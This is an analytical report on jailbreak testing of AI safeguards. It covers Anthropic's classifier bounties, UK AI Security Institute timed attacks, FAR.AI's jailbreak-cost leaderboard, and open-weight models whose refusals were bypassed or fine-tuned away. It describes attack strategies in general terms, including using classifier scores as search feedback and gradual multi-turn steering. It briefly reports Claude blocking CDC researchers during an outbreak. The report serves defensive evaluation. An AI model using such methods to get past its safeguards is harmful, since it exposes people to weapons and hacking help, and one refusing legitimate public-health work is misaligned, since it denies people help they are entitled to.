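On 3 February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration of its classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions in order. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the goal as testing the classifiers by looking for a universal jailbreak.

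Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that somebody had, after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective work. He added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder (2025), but a participant found one before the challenge ended.

Four entrants passed every level, obtaining detailed answers to all eight questions. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team, had a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. Hunter Senft-Grupp's was borderline, because the last question required feeding the model parts of the answer and some others needed substantial changes to the method. Valen Tagliabue, who finished first, and Andres Aldana used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. These distinctions matter for measuring the classifiers but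 would matter less to someone who wanted the eight answers.

Anthropic's total of 339 participants equals the number who passed the first question, so it seems to exclude anyone who tried but didn't pass it. The challenge began without prizes. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid a total of $55,000 to the four successful entrants.

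Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and closed the gaps it found. Both points are fair, but the first applies less to an attacker who knows enough chemistry to judge an answer without trying it.

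The grader also had faults. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one level short.

### Who gets to see the attacks

Pliny the Liberator entered at the urging of people on X and passed about four levels with a modified version of an old prompt before a fault occurred in the interface. VentureBeat reported that the fault let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model. Pliny then demanded open data and did not take part once prizes were offered. The notes to Latent Space's interview also list complaints about the grader's mistakes and about "goalpost moving".

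The pay strengthens Pliny's argument that the people who did the work should see the results. The $55,000 works out to about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, and all but four entrants earned nothing. Outside researchers might also have used the full collection of attacks to build better defences for other models, including those of companies that cannot afford a contest.

Publishing the whole collection would also have released working jailbreaks and detailed answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic did publish the winners' names, general descriptions of the most successful strategies and the number of people who passed each level, which is enough to judge the result but not to reproduce it. It could have met part of Pliny's demand by sharing the failed attempts or by giving vetted researchers access to the rest.

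Anthropic made its terms clearer for its later bounties but kept control. It added explicit rules on how it would store and use the data, and required participants to document how they had developed their attacks. Anyone who objected to giving Anthropic this material now knew in advance not to join, which affects who takes part in the tests.

### Four versions and a falling bill

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another contest in May 2025, this time by invitation only. The contest offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it closed, the participants moved directly to a new bounty.

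In a January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the classifiers across such campaigns. Attackers now faced eight questions, and the top prize rose from $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Refusals of real traffic |
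|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A universal jailbreak here means one that got the model to answer all eight questions at the half-detail standard. The four found against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' own estimate. The only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, although one attacker found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours.

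The clearest improvement is in computing overhead, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. In the final version, a probe that reads the model's activations checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The probe and the classifier rank jailbreak attempts less similarly than two ordinary classifiers do, so they are more likely to catch each other's misses.

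The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, mostly before the redesign. As the table shows, Anthropic's later build of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one does.

### The bounties before Fable 5

For Claude Fable 5, the main danger was hacking, so Anthropic trained similar classifiers on cyberattacks. When the classifiers flag a request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company expected the classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

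Gray Swan ran two contests for Anthropic before the launch. The public one had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones and had legitimate as well as criminal uses. The public contest used Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, fitted with the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data. The smaller private contest used Fable 5 itself, and its 2,000 submissions produced no successful jailbreak. Anthropic continued this contest with hourly pay, partly to keep discouraged participants interested.

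The system card lists several reasons for caution, including two limits on participants that real attackers with ordinary developer accounts do not face. Participants could not connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

Anthropic's internal test removed some of these handicaps. An AI attacker, based on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, had up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could go back whenever it was blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Each model had its normal safeguards, so the results show a large improvement across these releases against this particular attacker.

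Anthropic also hired outside firms, which mostly attacked the modified Opus 4.8. One, Trajectory Labs, used a single strategy to get the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Another, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. These results fit Anthropic's forecast of several days fairly well.

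### What a test proves when it finds nothing

The formula for independent attempts also works in reverse. If all *n* attempts failed, it sets a limit on *p*, here the chance that a single attempt reveals a universal jailbreak. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of *p* at which complete failure would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the 198,000 attempts on the final 2026 classifiers, the limit is about 1.5 in 100,000. The true rate may be much lower, but a rate at that limit would not protect a model from a crowd. Participants in the public challenge sent 300,000 messages in a week, and at that rate they would have about a 99% chance of at least one success.

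The attempts were also far from independent. Attackers made 198,000 of them in 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds on average, which is much too fast for each to be a new idea. Many must have been rewordings of the same attack or successive steps in it. If, for illustration, they represented 2,000 distinct ideas, the limit would be 1.5 in 1,000 ideas, a hundred times weaker.

Hours of work may be a better unit. The same rule then gives a limit of about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. This does rule out an easy target, because if such people could find one every 100 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be about 3 in 100 million. But at one per 580 hours, 50 people working 20 hours each would still have an 82% chance of finding at least one.

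The campaign was also too short to show that the final version is stronger than earlier ones. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers. At that rate, they would find 1.1 on average in the 198,000 attempts on the final version, and none about 32% of the time. They would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average at the old rate, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final version may well be better, and its design gives good reasons to think so.

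The limit applies only to people like those who took part, whatever unit it is measured in. Attackers in the bounty made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same formula, that gives a limit of about 0.5 in 100,000, a third of the limit for the final version. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, government testers got Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions within hours. Anthropic selects participants for ethical judgement, which excludes the people it most needs to know about, and its terms put off some of the most practised attackers, including Pliny.

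Prize rules influence what participants look for and report. In the prototype test, Anthropic paid once an answer was half as detailed as the unguarded model's, so nobody had a financial reason to go further. For the later versions, it added a bonus for fuller answers, raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and cut it for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. These changes steer effort towards the most dangerous kind of attack. They also give people less reason to submit a jailbreak that answers only three questions, which makes partial failures look rarer than they are.

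### What the attackers changed

The 2026 redesign followed from the attacks on the first system. Several of the most successful strategies in the public challenge disguised the model's answers, so Anthropic built the exchange classifier to address that weakness. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities in it less than half as often per attempt, but it cost 50% more to run than its predecessor. Anthropic developed the two-stage design and the probe to reduce that cost. The company's own staff and government testers also attacked these systems, so the improvements were not due to the bounties alone.

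Anthropic also used the attacks as data. It evaluated the probe on about 7,000 exchanges, drawn only from people whose work had never been used in training, which implies that other people's had. The researchers also adjusted the first stage of the two-stage classifier until it flagged the vast majority of attacks in the company's internal collection.

Some lessons had little to do with classifiers. After the error that let the system keep sending text after a block, Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end, since a software bug can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. Anthropic also began giving participants sample questions with the marking criteria, which improved the quality of their reports. It stopped issuing general credits for its models, which some people may have been using for other work, and instead gave participants access only to the test system.

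When Fable 5 returned to service in the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for security researchers to report possible hacking jailbreaks. Researchers can now attack Fable 5 itself, which the public contest before the launch did not allow.

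## The UK AI Security Institute's timed attempts

The UK AI Security Institute employs full-time specialists to attack advanced models, and developers give them inside information that bounty hunters don't get. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they have found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested.

### Why the institute uses a clock

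A pass-or-fail test can't show that one system is much harder to break than another when every system fails. The institute therefore records how long an expert works before finding a universal jailbreak. A strong universal jailbreak must produce answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, which excludes attacks that make the model much less capable.

A jailbreak that takes more hours gives the developer more chance to detect the attacker through monitoring, and it deters people who want quick results. The institute also argues that safeguards on the most capable models give everyone else time to prepare. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall quickly, so somebody will eventually offer that ability without good safeguards. Until then, defenders can use it to strengthen their own systems.

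Xander Davies of the institute calls time a "pretty rough" measure in *State of Jailbreaks* and says his team is looking for better ones. Timing starts when an expert begins attacking a particular system, so it leaves out the two years the team had already spent developing its methods. It also doesn't show whether a beginner could use the answers.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts tried to get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. For the second, they had to invent a new attack, which took over seven hours. The UK government described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations in its press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute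 gives clearest picture yet*.

The institute doesn't name the systems or say that the same company made both. The first time is how long an expert took to find and apply a known attack, while the second includes the research needed to create a new one. An expert might also break the second system in minutes if somebody published a jailbreak that worked on it.

Two timings also say little about the size of an improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least *k* times as long as the first is

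1/(1 + *k*)

For *k* = 40, that is about 2.4%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But under the same assumption, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from barely above 1 to about 1,560. The second system was probably harder to break, but 40 is a very imprecise estimate of how much harder.

Davies gives other timings that make a real improvement easier to believe. Among recent models from different companies, some took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Times also varied by type of misuse, and one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies thinks this is why public accounts of jailbreaking conflict. A company can accurately report strong protection against biological misuse while people on X post toxic answers from the same model.

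The institute found hardly any link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. In data from a contest it ran with Gray Swan, scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This supports Davies's view that the longer times come mostly from companies' investment in safeguards.

### The hacking tests of 2026

In 2026 the published timings moved from biology to hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns.

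The institute then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before the model's public launch on 9 July, reporting jailbreaks so that OpenAI could strengthen the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

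OpenAI estimates that the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but experts with inside help broke them in hours.

The results for Claude Fable 5 are harder to compare with the others in the series. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that breaking the model's hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but government testers got it to answer single hacking questions within hours. Both findings can be true because the testers' jailbreaks were narrow.

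The classifiers' training may also have contributed. Anthropic gave extra weight to long hacking tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. On a benchmark in which a model must write attacks on browser software, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A short exchange may end before the classifiers have enough evidence to block it.

These timings don't form a trend. The seven hours for a system in the 2025 report came from a biology test and the six hours for GPT-5.5 came from a hacking test, so the similar figures don't show that progress stopped. If hacking was among the subjects that had taken Davies's team ten minutes, six hours would be a large improvement. Davies also says that his team answered each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks, so six hours of its work in 2026 may represent a stronger defence than six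 hours would have in 2024.

### What inside access is worth

OpenAI gave the institute grey-box access, meaning the testers knew part of how the system worked. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policy and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer. They also saw the classifiers' labels while attacking.

Anthropic has given similar help to the UK institute and to CAISI, its US counterpart. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that both bodies tested several versions of the company's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The work was voluntary and continued after the models' release. The testers received early versions of the safeguards, documents about their design and known weaknesses, and the criteria for judging answers. They were in touch with Anthropic every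 day during critical phases.

Anthropic also supplied models with different amounts of protection, from no safeguards to the full set. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against one layer after another. They could also judge the quality of a jailbroken answer by comparing it with the unprotected model's answer.

The most valuable help may have been the classifier scores. An ordinary user learns only that the system blocked a request, but a tester who sees the score also learns whether the latest change brought the request closer to getting through. Suppose an attack depends on ten choices with two options each, and only one combination works. Somebody who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" would need about 512 attempts on average and might need 1,024. If each correct choice lowered the score, a tester could settle the choices one at a time, in about ten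 attempts. Real attacks don't divide so neatly, but the example shows how feedback can greatly shorten the search.

An outsider working alone would therefore usually need longer than the institute did, perhaps much longer. The institute expects a novice to take "far longer" than its experts to develop something like the seven-hour attack. An outsider also risks a ban, whereas the institute attacks with permission.

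A large group of outsiders can still make up for having less expertise and inside information than the institute. If outsiders hypothetically needed a hundred times as long as the institute took with GPT-5.5, thirty people could put in those 600 hours by working 20 hours each. New automated methods also made universal jailbreaks easier to find in 2026, which reduces the institute's advantage.

The institute's times are most useful for comparing systems that the same team attacked with similar help. They also give a rough minimum for how long an outsider starting from nothing would need. They are a poor guide to how long someone copying a published jailbreak would need, as the ten-minute result shows.

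### Why the bounties found less

Attackers in Anthropic's bounty for its final 2026 classifiers spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while the institute found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The results are compatible because they concern different companies' safeguards and different subjects. The bounty covered chemical and biological weapons, and few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with those. The institute's attempt covered hacking, and hacking requests are harder to block because security staff need much of the same help as criminal hackers.

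OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show a similar difference. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a difficult test set and 80.6% of the hacking cases. The share it missed was nearly four times as large for hacking as for biology, although the two sets may not have been equally hard.

The choice of subject can't explain everything. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage classifier, while the bounty hunters had found none. This comparison is better evidence than one between companies, because both groups attacked the same safeguards. But the experts also had automated tools, so we can't tell how much of their success came from skill.

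Skill probably matters a lot. A bounty's total hours include the time beginners spent on ideas an expert would have dismissed at once. The institute's testers can start with attacks that have worked before, and they may know which fixes a developer has already made. Anthropic finds that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge.

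A lower standard for success is a less convincing explanation. The bounty required answers to every question, and the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked on every request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI doesn't specify how detailed those answers had to be, so the two standards may differ somewhat.

The testers' incentives differ too. Bounty hunters earn nothing for hours that produce no result, so many will give up on a target that looks too hard, but the institute's staff earn a salary whether or not they succeed and can return for another round.

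A fairer comparison would give both groups the same information and the same target. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.6, when four private firms attacked the safeguards for more than a month. They could also read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels. Comparing their times with the institute's would help separate the effect of skill from that of access, but OpenAI's account of the firms' work doesn't include any timings.

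### What developers did with the findings

Anthropic individually fixed some of the weaknesses that government testers found. After a universal jailbreak got past its usual detection methods, Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness. Patching only that jailbreak would have been quicker but would have left the safeguards open to similar attacks.

OpenAI made several changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute's six-hour attack. It then gave the institute a version with a configuration error, so the testers could not check whether the final safeguards stopped the attack. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation and disclosed the problem in the system card.

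OpenAI also reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that other outside testers had found and verified, but those attacks may have differed from the institute's. When a developer changes a safeguard in response to a particular jailbreak, the most useful test is to have the people who found the jailbreak try again, including with variations, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without that test.

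For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported and worked to block them before launch. The institute still expects further testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI had also run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using computing time equivalent to over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 chip.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from these searches on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10%, and after further fixes it completed none. The safeguards clearly worked against that jailbreak, but the institute's results show that experts could still find universal jailbreaks that even such large searches had missed.

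disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers, called the GPT-5.6 findings "arguably worse" than the jailbreak that had led the US government to act against Fable 5, because they were universal and could unlock autonomous hacking. The institute had found the jailbreaks before launch, with inside access, and OpenAI had already worked on fixes. But the newsletter's headline put the public launch before the jailbreaks, which could give the impression that the institute had broken the finished product. The newsletter is still right to warn security teams not to assume that a developer's own testing has dealt with the danger.

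More companies have since agreed to this kind of testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic also promised to work more closely with the US government on tests before release.

OpenAI took a broader approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It put more effort into the model's own refusals and into safeguards that can connect evidence from separate conversations. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Before release, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses had not returned. These tests can't show how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

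The research list on the UK AI Security Institute's website, which ran to 23 November 2026, includes no timed jailbreak of Astra, GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. The test of Astra that the institute published in September examined whether, in a simulation, the model would attack software suppliers without permission. The institute may have tested the three models' safeguards without listing the results there, since developers publish some of its findings in their own system cards.

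## Models whose safeguards fail quickly or can be removed

The UK AI Security Institute's published timings mostly concern companies that had prepared for attack and helped with the tests. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, wanted a comparison that didn't depend on companies' descriptions of their own safeguards. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while a reliable jailbreak cost about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

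### How FAR.AI priced a jailbreak

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Software can combine these in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, had an experienced red teamer choose another 500, and sent all 1,500 to each of the four models.

The harmful requests covered five subjects: hacking and four kinds of weapons (chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear). Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination was first tried on eight requests per subject. Those that worked on at least half moved on to 24 more, and those that passed that round moved on to the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

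| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Experience made a large difference on Grok, where 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited weak subjects that the random search had already exposed.

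FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok in every subject. But in the technical results, none of the expert's combinations was universal for biology on Grok 4.5, although ten had been on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Most of the jailbreaks the random search found worked in only one subject.

The AI graders that decided which answers counted as jailbreaks were strict. When Timm and colleagues checked them against human judgements of 600 answers, the graders had counted 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the zeros are less reassuring than they look. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. In biology, where the graders missed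 33%, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. Ten jailbreaks still qualified as universal against Grok 4.3, but part of Grok 4.5's apparent improvement in biology could come from the grading.

### What the prices leave out

The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical minimum that FAR.AI calculated from failed attempts, and nobody broke either model for that amount. By the rule applied earlier to Anthropic's bounties, no success in 1,000 random tries means the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. With over 100 million combinations, a rate just under that limit would still leave about 300,000 that work.

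FAR.AI's test also used only attacks fixed in advance. It left out methods that query a model repeatedly and adjust to its answers, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Such methods can be especially effective against models that resist fixed attacks. The UK institute's experts, who adapt their attacks as they go and had inside help, often broke GPT-5.6 within hours. A model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still be broken by a skilled team within a day.

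The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Anyone else would have to write their own, although FAR.AI says a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks online in about fifteen minutes. The researchers tested chat only, not models working as agents, and they didn't check whether the answers were correct or how much they would help an attacker. The prices are most useful for separating the models that broke easily from those that resisted the attacks. A difference such as $58 versus $278 matters less, because almost anyone who can afford the lower price can afford the higher one.

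The security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top of its August ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, but Cisco's results look much worse for the leading models. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%.

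The same model could do badly on Cisco's test and well on FAR.AI's. Cisco's researchers steered each conversation gradually, which FAR.AI's fixed prompts could not do. Getting information about biological weapons, which counted as success in Cisco's test, can also mean getting much less than the detailed answers to three quarters of a set of dangerous questions that FAR.AI's test required.

Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. FAR.AI's score doesn't count such false positives, so a model that refused everything would top the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched in December, that measures how well a model's refusals withstand common attacks and how often it answers harmless requests.

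### A minimum standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds tested. FAR.AI set the standard at a level that some companies already reach with layered defences they have described publicly. It also advises developers to test combinations of attacks, since a model may resist each attack alone but not several together.

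A model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure, but if a model fails, better engineering could have prevented the jailbreaks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, and use it to decide which models and subjects need the most testing. Developers may learn to block the listed attacks and little else. FAR.AI has held back some attacks and plans to revise the standard, which should reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

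The companies that did well had spent more than a year improving their layered defences. Other developers can copy much of that work, but they have to choose to. A newer model doesn't automatically have better safeguards. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 in biology, but about as badly or worse in the other four subjects. Google has since released newer models too. In Gray Swan's November tests, which used different attacks, Gemini 4 Neon gave help with biological weapons in 6.2% of single attempts.

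### Two open-weight models

All the models on the July leaderboard were closed. FAR.AI examined two open-weight models separately and broke both almost completely.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 minutes and two and a half hours, each worked on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

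The testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have run the kinds of classifiers that closed-model developers use, so the open weights don't explain the failure. DeepSeek could also have trained the new model to resist a jailbreak that was already public.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported a similar result for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests, but up to 99.4% with one reusable jailbreak. Testing either model only with direct requests would have made its safeguards look excellent.

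### What happens after the download

The developer of a closed model can respond to a jailbreak after release by patching the model, adding a classifier, banning accounts or monitoring conversations. With an open-weight model, most of these measures depend on the user's cooperation. Users can keep the unpatched version and run it without the classifier. A model on a private machine needs no account and sends nothing back, so the developer can't ban its users or monitor their conversations.

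Refusal training is the one safeguard that comes with the weights, and users can remove that too. One way is to fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, reports that fine-tuning undid the safeguards of an open-weight DeepSeek model and of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The closed models were vulnerable because their developers let customers fine-tune them. Those developers could screen the customers' examples or withdraw the service, but DeepSeek could do neither for copies that people had downloaded.

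The size of the largest models restores a little control over how they are used. Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which can add classifiers and close accounts. But a well-funded attacker can rent the machines, and smaller models run on much cheaper equipment. The smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 needs only about 10 gigabytes by the same calculation.

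### OpenAI's worst-case test

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were OpenAI's first open-weight releases since 2019. In *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI presented them as resistant to jailbreaks and said they did about as well as its closed model o4-mini on standard tests. Within hours, Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots of instructions for making methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. The screenshots didn't establish whether the instructions would work. The method resembled ones Pliny had used on earlier OpenAI models.

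OpenAI had also tested what gpt-oss-120b could do in biology and hacking if its refusals failed. It used worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a copy of the model for dangerous work, as an attacker might, and measures what the copy can do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the models did not exceed the company's high-risk thresholds.

If that conclusion was right, Pliny's jailbreak added little danger in those two fields. Jailbreaking a model doesn't add to its knowledge, whereas OpenAI had tried to make its copy more dangerous. The jailbreak undermined OpenAI's claim about jailbreak resistance, but not its main reason for thinking the release was safe.

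The conclusion depends on OpenAI having trained its copy at least as well as any later attacker could. Attackers will have newer methods and tools, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if an attacker does better. A developer that relies on such a test therefore needs a wide gap between the copy's abilities and the danger threshold. The test also covered only biology and hacking, so it is a poor guide to the risk from instructions for making a nerve agent.

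When OpenAI released the models, it also opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for researchers to report new risks. Gülen thinks that posting the jailbreak publicly probably hurt Pliny's chances of winning a prize. OpenAI could use the findings to improve its next model and to warn companies hosting these two, but it could not fix copies that people had already downloaded. If OpenAI had held the challenge before the release, it could have changed the weights in response to the findings.

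### Limiting the ability itself

A developer that expects attackers to remove a model's refusals has to ask whether the model would be acceptable without them. If it wouldn't be, the developer can keep the weights private or publish them only after reducing the model's dangerous abilities.

Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.

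Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released version still solved far more tasks than the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Much of the ability evidently comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

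Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The released version of K3.1 Pro did not beat that score, though the uncut version would have. By this reasoning, the release gave attackers little they couldn't already download.

This is a weak limit over time, because if every developer may release a model slightly less capable than the best one available, open models can keep getting more dangerous as long as another developer releases a stronger one first. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a threshold that doesn't rise when a competitor releases a stronger model.

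People who have the weights can also try to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on security material. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would show how much of the reduction remains after such fine-tuning. The cuts Moonshot described concerned hacking, but FAR.AI also used its jailbreak to obtain harmful help with chemical and biological attacks.

Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their software, including older systems that get little attention. A delay between offering a model online and publishing its weights would preserve most of that benefit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* launched the model on the company's own services on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. FAR.AI published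 its jailbreak results on 9 November. With a longer delay, Moonshot could have responded to them before releasing the weights.

### Whether weak models make strong safeguards pointless

FAR.AI argues that security across the field depends heavily on the least protected models an attacker can reach. Switching to one of those models helps an attacker only if it can do the job, so Anthropic can still gain by making Fable 5 harder to break than Grok 4.5 if Grok 4.5 can't do what the attacker wants.

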